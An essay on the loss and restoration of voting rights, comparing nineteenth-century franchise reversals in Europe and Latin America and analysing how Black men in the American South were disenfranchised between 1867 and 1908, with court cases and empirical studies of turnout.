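Many nineteenth-century liberals sincerely believed that voting was less a right than a public function, like sitting on a jury, which called for independence and judgement. They thought a man who could not read, or who depended on a master for his living, would only vote as someone else told him, in effect giving that person a second vote. The theory of the vote as a commitment leaves out such beliefs, since in its model everyone votes for the tax rate that suits them. But these beliefs explain things that neither revolution nor party interest explains well, such as why Brazilian politicians from both parties supported an exclusion that gave neither a lasting advantage.

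Beliefs about capacity explain the timing less well. French conservatives distrusted the votes of the poor in 1848 and 1849 but did not act until 1850, when they began to lose by-elections. They also tended to judge whichever group was voting against them to be incapable. In 1850 they considered mobile urban workers unfit to vote, but not peasants, who were often less literate. Party advantage fits the timing in France and Ireland much better. In Colombia it helps explain why Liberals lost their enthusiasm for universal suffrage after 1856, but not why they had adopted it when Conservatives could already see who would benefit.

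A third account concerns coalitions that gave some people the vote while taking it from others. In *Disenfranchising Democracy*, Bateman argues that taking the vote away from some people helped political leaders hold their supporters together. The book covers the United States, Britain and France, but the pattern also fits parts of Latin America. Brazil and Peru both introduced direct elections while excluding the illiterate. Literate men of modest means had good reason to defend these reforms, which made their own votes more powerful while taking the vote from their illiterate neighbours.

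The dates below give a rough idea of how long the wide franchises lasted and how long men waited to get them back.

| Case | Wide vote in force | Restored | Years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, first republic | 1792–1795 | 1848 | 53 |
| Ireland, Catholic smallholders | 1793–1829 | 1884 | 55 |
| Prussia | 1848–1849 | 1918 | 69 |
| France, second republic | 1848–1850 | 1851 | 1.5 |
| Spain | 1868–1878 | 1890 | 12 |
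| Colombia, national elections | 1853–1886, varying by state from 1863 | 1936 | 50 |
| Brazil | 1824–1881 | 1985 | 104 |
| Peru | 1860–1895 | 1979 | 84 |

The table uses a broad definition of restoration. It leaves out the powerless suffrage of 1799 under Bonaparte, but it counts the suffrage Louis-Napoleon restored in 1851 and Spain's managed elections after 1890.

The four grants that followed a revolution or an uprising lasted three years, one year, two years and ten years, while those made in quieter circumstances lasted more than thirty. This is a difficulty for the theory that the vote secures a promise where the danger is greatest, and it fits the suspicion that the conditions that produce a grant also make it insecure. The comparison needs caution, however. It includes only cases in which the vote was lost, so it can't show how often that happens, and it leaves out grants made under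 threat that survived, which would look quite different.

The exclusions ended sooner where politicians stood to gain from restoring the vote. In France after 1850 and Spain after 1878, the excluded men had recently been voters, they were numerous in the towns, and a faction of the elite saw an advantage in taking up their cause. Few politicians had such a reason to support illiterate peasants in Brazil and Peru. Once these peasants were off the rolls, no politician lost an election by ignoring them, and a government could keep the electorate small without another law by not building rural schools. Brazil's republicans dropped the income requirement when they overthrew the emperor in 1889 but kept the literacy test. The share of Brazilians voting did not return to its level of the early 1870s until 1945, by which time literate women could also vote. Brazilians who could not read did not vote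 again until the municipal elections of November 1985.

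## How Black men lost the vote in the American South, 1867 to 1908

Black men in most of the American South gained the vote in 1867, two years after the Civil War, and by 1908 nearly all of them had lost it. From 1870, the United States Constitution forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race, and nobody repealed that rule. Bateman cites the political scientist Richard Valelly's finding that no otherwise stable democracy has ever expelled so many people from its electorate. As an example of how people describe American history, Bateman quotes the phrase "a gradual movement toward democracy with no reverses" from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book.

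### A vote imposed by the victors

In March 1867 Congress, which northern Republicans controlled, put ten of the eleven defeated states under military commanders. Under the Reconstruction Acts, a state that wanted its seats in Congress back had to write a new constitution acceptable to Congress. The state had to let men of all races vote for the delegates who wrote the constitution, and the constitution had to guarantee them the same right in later elections. Army officers supervised the registration of voters.

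Richard Pildes (2000), in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon*, notes that almost half the voters in the next Southern elections were Black. For a time, Black men were a majority of voters in Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, partly because the law barred thousands of former Confederates from voting, and other white men refused to take part. Black turnout approached 90 per cent in many elections. About 2,000 Black men held public office in these years, from county offices to the US Senate. Southern voters elected more Black legislators in 1872 than in any later election until the 1990s.

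The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, was meant to make Black men's right to vote permanent. It forbids the United States and every state to deny or abridge the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude", and it lets Congress pass laws to enforce the ban. Opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to repeal it. Lawyers call a provision entrenched when it is harder to repeal than ordinary law.

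The amendment was narrower than some of its supporters wanted. Congress debated versions that would also have banned property and education tests, but dropped them, partly because some northern states had such tests themselves. A state could therefore still deny a man the vote because he was poor or could not read, but not because he was Black.

### Violence, and two decisions in 1876

White Southerners who wanted to end Black voting worked mainly through the Democratic Party and armed groups allied with it, first the Ku Klux Klan and later groups such as Louisiana's White League. Employers also helped. In Montgomery, Alabama, one employer saw one of his labourers in line to vote and fired him on the spot.

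Congress responded with the Enforcement Act of 1870 and further laws in 1871, which made it a federal crime to interfere with voting rights. Federal enforcement could work when the government committed soldiers and lawyers to it. In South Carolina, President Ulysses Grant sent troops, prosecutors brought hundreds of cases, and the state's Klan collapsed.

The deadliest attack came at Colfax, Louisiana, in April 1873, after a disputed election left two sets of men claiming the local offices. A white force attacked the Black Republicans who held the courthouse and massacred at least 105 of them as they surrendered. Federal prosecutors won three convictions for conspiring to deprive two of the victims of their constitutional rights. In March 1876 the Supreme Court overturned those convictions and, on the same day, struck down part of the Enforcement Act in a case from Kentucky.

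The Kentucky case, *United States v. Reese* (1876), concerned election inspectors who had refused the vote of William Garner, a Black citizen. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment gave citizens a right to be free of racial discrimination in voting but did not give anyone the right to vote, so Congress could punish only that discrimination. Two sections of the act were broader. One penalized officials for any wrongful refusal of a vote, and the other penalized anyone who obstructed a voter by force, bribery or threats, whatever the motive. Waite declined to read a racial limit into a criminal statute that did not contain one, so the Court struck down both sections.

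In the Colfax case, *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the convictions rested on a different section, which covered conspiracies against rights that the Constitution or federal law had "granted or secured". Waite held that the states had the duty to protect life and liberty, and that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, restrained state governments but added nothing to one citizen's rights against another. It was therefore up to Louisiana to punish private men who murdered their neighbours. The counts about voting failed on the narrower ground that prosecutors had not alleged a racial motive in the indictment, though Waite wrote that "we may suspect that race was the cause of the hostility".

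*Reese* thus took away the parts of the act best suited to prosecuting dishonest officials and violent crowds, while *Cruikshank* required prosecutors to allege and prove a racial motive in each private attack on a voter. Congress still had the power to protect voters after both decisions. Waite said in *Reese* only that Congress had "not as yet" passed an appropriate law, and in 1884 the Court upheld the convictions of men who had beaten a Black voter over a congressional election. But Democrats had won the House in 1874 and had no interest in passing a better-drafted act.

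### After the soldiers left

By then Mississippi had shown what would happen without federal protection. In the state election of 1875, armed Democrats broke up Republican meetings and killed Republican organizers. The governor asked Washington for troops but did not get them. In Yazoo County, where most people were Black, officials recorded seven Republican votes.

The 1876 presidential election ended in a dispute over the returns from three Southern states. In the settlement that made him president, the Republican Rutherford Hayes agreed to stop using the army to protect the South's last Republican governments, in Louisiana and South Carolina. The soldiers left the statehouses in April 1877, and both governments fell.

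Black men continued to vote for years afterwards. Pildes reports that two-thirds of adult Black men voted in the presidential election of 1880, and that half still voted in important races for governor in the 1890s. In Grimes County, Texas, a coalition of Black and white voters was winning elections as late as 1898. But turnout varied widely between places. *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2012) compares turnout across Mississippi's counties. In 1876, it was slightly higher in counties where more of the population was Black. By 1888, before the state changed its constitution, it was much lower in those counties than elsewhere.

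Recorded votes were also not always counted. Benjamin Tillman, who led the campaign against Black voting in South Carolina, later boasted in the US Senate: "We stuffed ballot boxes. We shot them. We are not ashamed of it."

The House of Representatives was one remaining check, because it judges disputes over its own members' elections. According to Pildes, the House set aside more than 30 Southern results between 1869 and 1900 because of fraud, violence or intimidation against Black voters. In the last twenty years of the century it seated 26 Republicans or Populists whom fraud had kept out. (The Populists were a farmers' party that competed with the Democrats for poor white votes and sometimes sought Black ones.) A Democrat who stole a congressional election could therefore lose the seat, but the House had no power over elections for sheriff or state legislator.

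Republicans made their last serious attempt to restore federal protection in 1890, when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Henry Cabot Lodge, a representative from Massachusetts, sponsored a bill that would have let a small number of citizens in any district ask a federal court to appoint supervisors for a congressional election. The supervisors would have inspected the registration lists, watched the voting and certified the count. The original Constitution lets Congress regulate congressional elections, so the bill did not depend on the Fifteenth Amendment alone, and much of the reasoning in *Reese* did not apply to it.

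The House passed the Lodge bill in July 1890 by 155 votes to 149. Republican leaders in the Senate delayed it until winter to pass a tariff first. When they took it up, Democrats filibustered, and several Republicans from the western silver-mining states cared more about a bill to coin silver. In January 1891 these senators helped the Democrats set the Lodge bill aside, the last time by 35 votes to 34.

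Three years later a Democratic Congress repealed most of the election laws left over from Reconstruction. Pildes quotes a committee report that called for removing "every trace of the reconstruction measures" from the statute books.

### Mississippi's constitution and its imitators

Mississippi's constitutional convention met in August 1890, while the Lodge bill was waiting in the Senate. Democrats had controlled the state for fifteen years, but they wanted new rules partly because they had relied on fraud. One delegate, Judge J. J. Chrisman, told the convention that Mississippi had not had a full vote and fair count since 1875. Fraud had to be repeated at every election. It also gave the House grounds for unseating congressmen, and white factions could use it against each other. Legal disenfranchisement would keep Black men from voting even if federal supervisors counted every ballot honestly.

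The convention had 134 members, one of them Black, and it put its constitution into force without a popular vote. Mississippi's supreme court later said that the delegates had "swept the field of expedients" to obstruct Black voting while staying within the limits of the federal Constitution, a passage the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898).

The opinion in *Williams* quotes the clauses. A voter had to have lived in the state for two years and in his election district for one, which excluded many tenant farmers, who often moved at the end of a season. He also had to have paid all his taxes for the two previous years by 1 February of the election year, nine months before a November election, and had to show proof at the polls. These taxes included a **poll tax**, a flat charge on each man whatever his income. The state could not seize property to collect it, so in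 practice the penalty for not paying was losing the vote. In Alabama the tax was $1.50 a year and unpaid tax accumulated, so a man who had missed ten years owed $15, a large sum for a sharecropper with little cash.

Men also lost the vote if they were convicted of certain crimes, including theft, arson, bigamy and obtaining goods under false pretences, but not murder. The state court explained that because the convention could not discriminate against the Black race, it had discriminated against the race's "characteristics" and against the offences it supposed Black criminals committed.

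From 1892 a Mississippi voter also had to pass a **literacy test** by reading any section of the state constitution. Under the **understanding clause**, a man who could not read could still qualify if he could understand a section when an official read it to him or give "a reasonable interpretation" of it. The official judged the answer, so he could pass an illiterate white man on an easy section and fail a Black schoolteacher on a hard one, and the law did not require him to record why.

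Several states made the ballot itself a reading test. Jones and colleagues describe laws that required a voter to put separate ballots for different offices into as many as eight boxes. One ballot in the wrong box could invalidate all of them, and the laws barred anyone from helping the voter.

The **grandfather clause** let states apply a strict test without losing illiterate white voters. Louisiana's version, according to Medina's *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*, exempted men who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, along with their adult male descendants. That was two months before the Reconstruction Acts became law. Alabama instead exempted veterans of listed wars, including Confederate soldiers, and their descendants.

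The **white primary** was the one device that named race openly. A primary is the election in which a party's supporters choose its candidates, and in a state where Democrats won every general election, the Democratic primary decided who took office. Party rules restricted it to white men. Party officials argued that the Fifteenth Amendment bound governments and that a party was a private club. Texas undermined this argument by writing the exclusion into state law, and the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1927. The party then went back to excluding Black voters through its own rules, and the Court did not strike down the last version of the white primary until 1953.

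Other states followed Mississippi over the next eighteen years. South Carolina held a convention in 1895, Louisiana in 1898, Alabama in 1901 and Virginia from 1901 to 1902. North Carolina amended its existing constitution in 1900, Texas in 1902 and Georgia in 1908. Arkansas, Florida and Tennessee relied mainly on poll taxes and ballot laws.

The men who wrote these rules usually came from the richest, landowning part of the Democratic Party. Pildes, following the historian J. Morgan Kousser, argues that they also meant to disenfranchise poor white men who might vote for Populists. Mississippi's registration figures are consistent with this. The number of registered Black voters fell by 95 per cent, from 189,884 just before the convention to 8,615 in 1892, but the number of registered white voters also fell, from 118,890 to 68,127.

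Landowning Democrats feared a coalition like the one in North Carolina, where Republicans and Populists, with Black support, won the legislature in 1894 and the governorship in 1896. Democrats took the legislature back in 1898 after a campaign of intimidation, and two days after the election armed white men overthrew the city government of Wilmington. The state adopted its disenfranchising amendment in 1900. In Alabama, election fraud, an older way of nullifying Black votes, helped pass the 1901 constitution, which disenfranchised Black voters by law. In the official count, the constitution lost in most of the state but won overall because of huge majorities in counties where most people were Black.

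### Louisiana's registration rolls

Louisiana recorded its registered voters by race, so the reversal there is easier to follow than elsewhere. The percentages below are Kousser's, as Pildes reports them, and show how many adult men of each race were registered on 1 January.

| Year | Black men | White men | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 93.0% | 96.3% | Old rules |
| 1897 | 95.6% | 103.2% | Old rolls |
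| 1898 | 9.5% | 46.6% | New registration laws |
| 1902 | 2.9% | 58.9% | Constitution of 1898 |
| 1904 | 1.1% | 52.5% | Constitution of 1898 |

The white figure for 1897 is impossible, so the early rolls must have included men who had died, moved away or never existed. Pildes suggests that officials padded the rolls to make ballot-box stuffing less visible. The 130,334 Black voters on the rolls in 1896 are therefore an upper limit on the number who could vote, and probably well above the number whose votes officials counted honestly.

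Padded rolls cannot explain the whole fall in Black registration, because white registration was counted from the same kind of rolls. During 1897, white registration fell by a little more than half, while Black registration fell by nine-tenths. Most of the loss came before the new constitution, through registration laws that an ordinary legislature passed. The much smaller remaining electorate then chose the delegates to the 1898 convention.

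The delegates were open about their aim. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, Thomas Semmes, who chaired the convention's judiciary committee, said it was "to establish the supremacy of the white race in this State" as far as the law allowed. The constitution took effect without a popular vote and required everyone to register again, according to 64 Parishes, a reference work on Louisiana. The text reproduced in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010) gave illiterate white men without property until 1 September 1898, less than four months after the constitution was adopted, to claim the exemption, and permanently denied it to anyone who missed the date.

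By 1900 Louisiana had 125,437 registered white voters and 5,320 registered Black voters. In 1910 the state had 730 Black men registered, fewer than one in 200 of those eligible, and 27 of its 60 parishes (counties) had no registered Black voters. The lowest figure, 598, came in 1922.

The convention also based seats in the legislature on total population, so Black residents who could not vote still counted. In a parish where four people in five were Black, each white voter had roughly five times the weight of a voter in an all-white parish. The rule gave the planters of the river parishes an advantage over white farmers in the hills, some of whom had voted Populist.

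### What the Supreme Court said it could not do

Mississippi's voting rules reached the Supreme Court through a murder trial. An all-white grand jury indicted Henry Williams, an all-white jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to hang. Only qualified voters could serve on juries, so his lawyer, Cornelius Jones, argued that the voting rules had unlawfully kept Black men from serving.

Justice Joseph McKenna rejected the argument in 1898. He acknowledged the state court's remark about expedients but said "nothing tangible" followed from it. The clauses did not mention race, and in his view they reached "weak and vicious white men" as well as Black ones. He held that a discriminatory purpose did not matter unless the laws themselves or the officials applying them carried it out, and that Williams had not shown in detail how officials had done so.

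McKenna contrasted this with *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, an 1886 case from San Francisco. Officials there had refused laundry permits to some 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to all but one of the others, and the Court struck down the apparently neutral rule because of how officials used it. In Mississippi, McKenna wrote, the record showed "only that evil was possible". Pildes points out that this worried the disenfranchisers because it implied that a plaintiff with better evidence might win.

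Jackson Giles tried to supply that evidence in a lawsuit. He was a literate Black man who worked as a janitor in Montgomery's federal courthouse and had voted there from 1871 to 1901. Booker T. Washington, the most influential Black leader of the time, publicly advised Black Southerners against political agitation but secretly arranged and paid for the suit.

Alabama's 1901 constitution set rules for voter registration in two stages. Until the end of 1902, a man could register for life if he was a veteran or the descendant of one, or if registrars judged that he had good character and understood the duties of a citizen. After that, an applicant had to either be able to read and write and have worked regularly, or own 40 acres of land or property worth $300. Giles alleged that during the easier first stage, registrars had enrolled every white man who applied but had refused him and thousands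 of other qualified Black men because of their race. The state did not dispute these allegations for the purposes of the appeal.

In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, gave two reasons. One was that Giles called the whole registration scheme a fraud on the Constitution, yet asked the Court to register him under it. If Giles was right, Holmes argued, ordering his registration would make the Court a party to the fraud by "adding another voter to its fraudulent lists". This reasoning left victims with less legal recourse the more thoroughly a state discriminated.

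Holmes's other reason was that a federal court had no practical means of dealing with "the people of the State in a body". Giles's complaint was, in effect, that most white people in Alabama intended to keep Black people from voting. If that intent and a conspiracy existed, Holmes wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". An order would be "an empty form" unless the Court was prepared to have its own officers supervise the voting. Apart from money damages for individuals, relief from a great political wrong would have to come from the people of the state or from the political branches of the national government.

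Holmes was right that a court's power is limited. A court can usually compel one registrar because everyone else, including the sheriff, will accept its order. It has much less power when the registrars, the sheriffs and most of the jurors all oppose the order. But the Court never issued an order, so the opinion does not prove that one would have failed. Justice David Brewer, dissenting, thought the case was an ordinary one: Giles had a right to register, officials had denied it, and their treating many others the same way "does not destroy his rights". The Court could also have declared the clauses void and left Alabama to defy it openly, which would at least have put the matter before Congress and the president.

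Giles took the hint and sued again, this time for damages. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled that if the registration scheme was void, the registrars had no power to enrol him and so had done him no legal harm, and if it was valid, the law protected their decisions. In 1904 the US Supreme Court let that ruling stand. About a month later the House of Representatives considered a challenge to a South Carolina election, based on the claim that the state's new constitution had unlawfully disenfranchised thousands of Black voters. The House declined to decide the question and left it to the courts, although Holmes had told Black voters to seek relief from Congress.

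In 1915 the Court struck down grandfather clauses in *Guinn v. United States*. By then the deadlines for using them had mostly passed, and Pildes notes that the ruling's main practical effect was to expose more white men to the literacy tests.

### What the Southern case tests

Congress imposed Black men's right to vote on the Southern states after their military defeat, so Southern planters never conceded it. Their later actions are therefore weak evidence about whether elites keep promises they make themselves.

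The South is a better test than France of Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that voters backed by parties are hard to shut out. Black Southerners had the vote for about thirty years, turned out in very large numbers, and belonged to one of the two national parties. They had far more experience and organization than the French workers who lost the vote in 1850 after two years, but they still lost it. Their organization did make exclusion slow and difficult, and their opponents needed a quarter of a century of killing, fraud, statutes and new constitutions to complete it.

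One reason is that Reconstruction changed who held power in law much more than who held it in practice. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* (2008), emphasize that the planters kept their land. In five counties of western Alabama, 18 of the 25 largest landowners in 1870 came from families that had been in the landed elite in 1860. A Black voter often rented his farm from one of these families and bought his supplies on their credit, and the planters used the power they recovered to keep farm labour cheap. In Acemoglu and Robinson's view, the planters made up for lost legal power with violence and economic pressure. That fits the 1870s and 1880s well, but it doesn't by itself explain why the planters went on to rewrite the law. The Populist challenge and the burden of constant fraud better explain the timing.

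The national government did make a promise, and its conduct looks more like a commitment problem. In the late 1860s Republicans in Congress needed Black votes to hold the South and secure the results of the war. After the elections of 1894 and 1896 they had majorities built almost entirely on the North and West, and in 1896 the House began to refuse challenges to the new Southern constitutions. Northern voters had little reason to object, since by 1913 nine states outside the South had added their own English reading tests, according to History Matters, a history teaching site. The United States was also restricting the vote in the Philippines and Puerto Rico, which it had taken from Spain.

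Self-interest does not fully explain why Republicans stopped protecting Black voters. The party still wanted Southern votes in 1877, when Hayes withdrew the soldiers, and in 1891, when the Lodge bill failed because a few senators put another goal first. People who promise protection can fail to provide it because they are divided or busy, even when they would still gain from keeping the promise.

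Entrenchment protected the Fifteenth Amendment from repeal but did not ensure its enforcement. Repeal would have required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the amendment's opponents never came close. They blocked enforcement with the votes of 35 senators on one day in January 1891. The amendment did force Southern states to use voting tests that never mentioned race, which took the vote from many poor white men and let a few Black men keep it. Congress also relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act of 1965, but by then a Black man who was 21 in Louisiana in 1898 would have been 88.

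## What each method did: the Southern estimates

Black men in the South lost the vote partly through armed groups and dishonest counts, and partly through poll taxes, literacy tests and new constitutions. Scholars have disagreed since the 1940s about which of these mattered most. If force had already made the right useless before legislators acted, changes in the law are a poor guide to when people lose a right. But a right that survives only on paper may be more valuable than it seems if the laws themselves caused most of the loss.

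### Key, Kousser and the Georgia poll tax

The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the laws recorded something that had already happened. In a passage that Jones and colleagues quote, he called them "a fait accompli", the result of deeper processes such as fraud, intimidation and white hostility to Black voting. In *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974), Kousser argued instead that Black voting had fallen only modestly before the laws, and that the fall mattered mainly because it allowed Democrats to pass them.

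Kousser supported this by comparing Georgia with Florida. Democrats governed both states after 1877, and Black voters in both faced violence and fraud. But Georgia required voters to pay a poll tax throughout the 1880s, and Florida did not until 1889. In the 1880 presidential election, about half of Georgia's adult men voted, compared with more than four-fifths of Florida's. Force alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Still, a comparison of only two states is weak evidence, and Democrats had retaken Georgia several years before Florida, so Georgia's Republicans had been losing ground for longer.

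Georgia's later history also counts against Key. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States*, trace the state's poll tax to the Republican constitution of 1868. Many Black Georgians supported the tax because it was meant to fund public schools. Democrats kept it and used it against them, but 28.3 per cent of Black Georgians were still registered in 1904. The state adopted a literacy test in 1908, and by 1910 their registration rate had fallen to 4.3 per cent.

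Most Southern states kept no record of votes by race, so later researchers had to compare counties. If turnout fell furthest where the most Black men lived, they infer that Black men stopped voting. This can mislead if white men in those counties changed their behaviour too. Stuffed ballot boxes also distort the estimates, because invented votes count as turnout. When a new law made stuffing unnecessary, recorded turnout would drop even if no real voter had been kept from voting.

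### Neighbouring counties across a state line

Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, used data from 1870 to 1920 to compare neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These neighbors usually had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but one could be in a state with a poll tax or literacy test while the other was not.

Each additional device cut turnout by 8 to 12 per cent in presidential elections, 10 to 15 per cent in congressional elections and 20 to 22 per cent in elections for governor. These are percentages of existing turnout, so a 10 per cent cut lowers a county's turnout from 60 per cent to 54. Turnout in the paired counties had not begun to diverge before the laws passed. Naidu also paired border counties with neighbours in the same state, where the law was the same, and found no effect.

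Naidu concludes that Kousser was right about the laws, but the design cannot show whether Key was wrong about force. Threats and violence crossed state lines, so comparing neighbours cancels out their effect and measures only what the law added to what force had already done on both sides. The design also cannot reliably separate the effect of the poll tax from that of the literacy test, since many states adopted both at about the same time.

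### Ballot laws and the two stages

In their 2012 paper, Jones and colleagues tried to measure the effects of law and force together, using counties in ten Southern states from 1876 to 1912. Before a state had restrictive laws, Black turnout was already falling by about 1.5 percentage points every four years relative to white turnout. A poll tax and a literacy test together lowered it by another 4 to 5 points. At the earlier pace, a drop that size would have taken 11 or 12 years, so on this estimate the laws sped up an existing decline.

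The numbers look small because the paper divides votes by the whole population, including women and children. Only about a fifth of the population were men over 21, so the effect of the laws among men who could otherwise have voted was roughly 20 to 25 percentage points.

Some informal methods had effects of similar size. On the same whole-population measure, a lynching in a county in the year before an election cut Black turnout there by 3 to 6 points if the state had not yet passed restrictive laws. Lynchings just across a state border also reduced turnout, which suggests that fear, rather than something about the state's own government, caused the drop. Having a Democratic governor, who appointed the election officials, cut Black turnout by a little over 4 points.

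Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024) returned to the question with a stricter design in *Disenfranchisement*. They measured turnout among men entitled to vote, followed each state from six years before its first restrictive law to four years after, and compared it with states that had not yet passed one. The first law cut Black turnout by 16 to 22 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues then estimated the effects of two kinds of law separately. Ballot laws, such as multiple-box rules and secret ballots without party symbols, cut Black turnout by 15 to 24 percentage points. Poll taxes and literacy tests cut it by about 5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The draft's conclusion gives smaller figures for both, which do not match its results. Jones and colleagues infer that Democrats first manipulated elections through violence, fraud and ballot laws, and later removed voters from the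 rolls through constitutional change. They conclude that the first stage reduced Black turnout more, and Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) repeat this conclusion in the published version.

This appears to support Key, but the 2024 draft counts ballot laws as manipulation even though they are laws. The 2012 paper grouped them with literacy tests as formal restrictions, and this difference in classification explains part of the difference between the two papers' conclusions. The draft's firmest result is that ordinary statutes about how people cast their ballots did more damage than constitutional rules about who could vote.

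Ballot laws also usually came first, so a poll tax could only remove the voters who were left. In Alabama and South Carolina, the poll tax and literacy test came at least ten years after the ballot law, outside the period the main design covers. The estimated effect of ballot laws is still much larger in a version that uses every year from 1876 to 1912.

### Mississippi's registration books

Mississippi is an exception to the lack of records by race, because answers filed in the federal government's 1962 voting rights suit against the state gave each county's registration by race for 1896. Using these records, Bertocchi and Dimico (2012), in *De Jure and de Facto Determinants of Power*, found that 14.3 per cent of Black men were registered in the average county, while Kousser's statewide estimate was 8.5 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the county average gives small counties the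 same weight as large ones, and registration was higher where fewer Black men lived.

For earlier elections, Bertocchi and Dimico had to estimate Black registration from total turnout. Their estimates are 36 per cent in 1884, 32.5 per cent in 1888 and 10.7 per cent in 1892, after the new constitution. If these are roughly accurate, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because about two-thirds of Black men were already unregistered before the convention met, and the share who were registered then fell by about two-thirds by 1892.

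Bertocchi and Dimico also compared Mississippi's turnout with Alabama's, because Alabama had no poll tax or literacy test until 1901. Their figures for presidential elections, with North Carolina added, are below.

| Election | Mississippi | Alabama | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 75.6% | 72.0% | 86.3% |
| 1888 | 45.9% | 56.8% | 84.9% |
| 1892 | 20.3% | 69.6% | 79.4% |
| 1900 | 19.1% | 42.4% | 71.7% |

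The apparent effect of Mississippi's constitution depends heavily on the years compared. Between 1888 and 1892, turnout fell by 26 percentage points in Mississippi and rose by 13 in Alabama, where Populists were challenging the Democrats, so the gap between the two states widened by 38 points. Between 1888 and 1900, it widened by only 12.

Bertocchi and Dimico's own estimate, which allows for race and each state's long-term trend, is lower still. They find a fall of about 9 points in presidential elections, barely distinguishable from zero, and no clear effect in congressional ones. Their estimate may be too low, because a trend line fitted through a sudden drop will absorb some of the drop. Alabama is also an imperfect comparison, since it passed its own ballot law in the early 1890s.

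In Mississippi, turnout was lower in counties with more Black men even before the 1890 constitution, and in presidential elections this pattern grew stronger afterwards. Bertocchi and Dimico take this to mean that the constitution made an existing exclusion official. That interpretation is reasonable for Mississippi but fits North Carolina badly, where more than 70 per cent of men were still voting in 1900, the year the state adopted its disenfranchising amendment.

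### Why the estimates differ

The broadest study, *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024), also found that the poll tax lowered turnout most. It used results for president and governor from every state over 101 years. In the South, a poll tax lowered turnout by about 18 percentage points, a lasting ban on voting by people with felony convictions by 10, and a literacy test by 8. Switching to a state-printed secret ballot had no clear effect. Literacy tests outside the South had no measurable effect, so how officials used a test probably mattered more than its wording.

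Gray and Jenkins call these results suggestive, because states did not adopt such laws at random. They also found no sign in their statewide figures that literacy tests did more harm where more Black people lived, which led them to suspect that the tests mainly disenfranchised poor white men. But in their county figures, almost all of the effect was in heavily Black counties.

| Study | Comparison | Whose turnout | Estimated fall |
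|---|---|---|---|
| Naidu | Neighbouring counties across a state line | All voters | 8–22% for each poll tax or literacy test |
| Jones and colleagues, 2012 | Counties with more and fewer Black residents | Black voters, as a share of the whole Black population | 4–5 points for a poll tax and literacy test together |
| Jones and colleagues, 2024 | The same, against states with no such law yet | Black men entitled to vote | 15–24 points for ballot laws, about 5 for poll taxes or literacy tests |
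| Bertocchi and Dimico | Mississippi and Alabama | All voters | About 9 points in presidential elections |
| Gray and Jenkins | States with and without each law, 1870–1970 | All eligible voters | 18 points for a poll tax, 8 for a literacy test |

Putting the estimates in the same units removes some of the disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of men vote in a county where 40 per cent of men are Black. A 10 per cent cut in turnout, typical of Naidu's results, would lower turnout by 6 percentage points. If everyone who stopped voting was Black, Black turnout would fall by 15 points, close to the 2024 estimate for a state's first restrictive law.

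Naidu found that the secret ballot had no effect on voting, whereas Jones and colleagues found that ballot laws caused most of the measurable damage. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two studies handled timing differently. Naidu averaged election results over each decade, so a ballot law and a poll tax passed a few years apart often fall in the same period. Jones and colleagues dated each state's exclusion from its first restrictive law, which was usually a ballot law. Gray and Jenkins's estimates also depend on what happened when states repealed their poll taxes, beginning with North Carolina in 1920. By then women could vote and much else had changed.

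Most of these estimates imply that the laws removed many voters, so Key was wrong to treat the laws as a formality. But Kousser's claim that the earlier losses were small is hard to accept for Mississippi, where presidential turnout fell by 30 points between 1876 and 1888. None of the studies measures the full effect of force, which was used in every Southern state and left few records.

### What Black Southerners lost with the vote

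Naidu also estimated that each additional disenfranchising device reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no clear effect in white schools. The value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5 per cent, and the Black population fell by about 4 per cent as people moved away. Naidu calculates from these changes that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent.

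The income figure is a rough measure of T, the value of a vote per period in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. It depends on Naidu's own model of land and labour markets, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the effects on schools. When Naidu used all Southern counties instead of only border counties, the estimated rise in land values halved and was no longer statistically significant, and the estimated fall in the Black share of the population disappeared. Jones and colleagues argue, however, that studies of this kind understate the harm to schools, because Black voters had lost much of their influence before the laws passed.

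Black schools did not close altogether, partly because Black families could leave. North Carolina's school superintendent warned in 1910 that further attacks on Black schooling would drive away workers whom white employers needed. Being able to leave gave Black families some power in practice after they lost the vote, though much less than voting had.

Some of the gains from the vote lasted. Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2026), in *Was freedom road a dead end?*, measured how firmly Washington enforced Reconstruction in each county by the location of federal troops and of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves. Their summary of the research, *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South*, reports that counties with a stronger federal presence had more registered Black voters and more Black officeholders. A larger share of Black children in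 these counties were in school in 1880, and Black residents were still more likely to have skilled jobs and to own homes or farms in 1910. These effects were all weaker where cotton planters dominated.

The army and the Bureau did not choose their locations at random, so some of these places might have done better anyway. But if the result is right, the formula for a revocable vote omits benefits that last after the vote is gone, such as the ability to read, which Southern Democrats could not take away.

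### Voters who approved disenfranchisement

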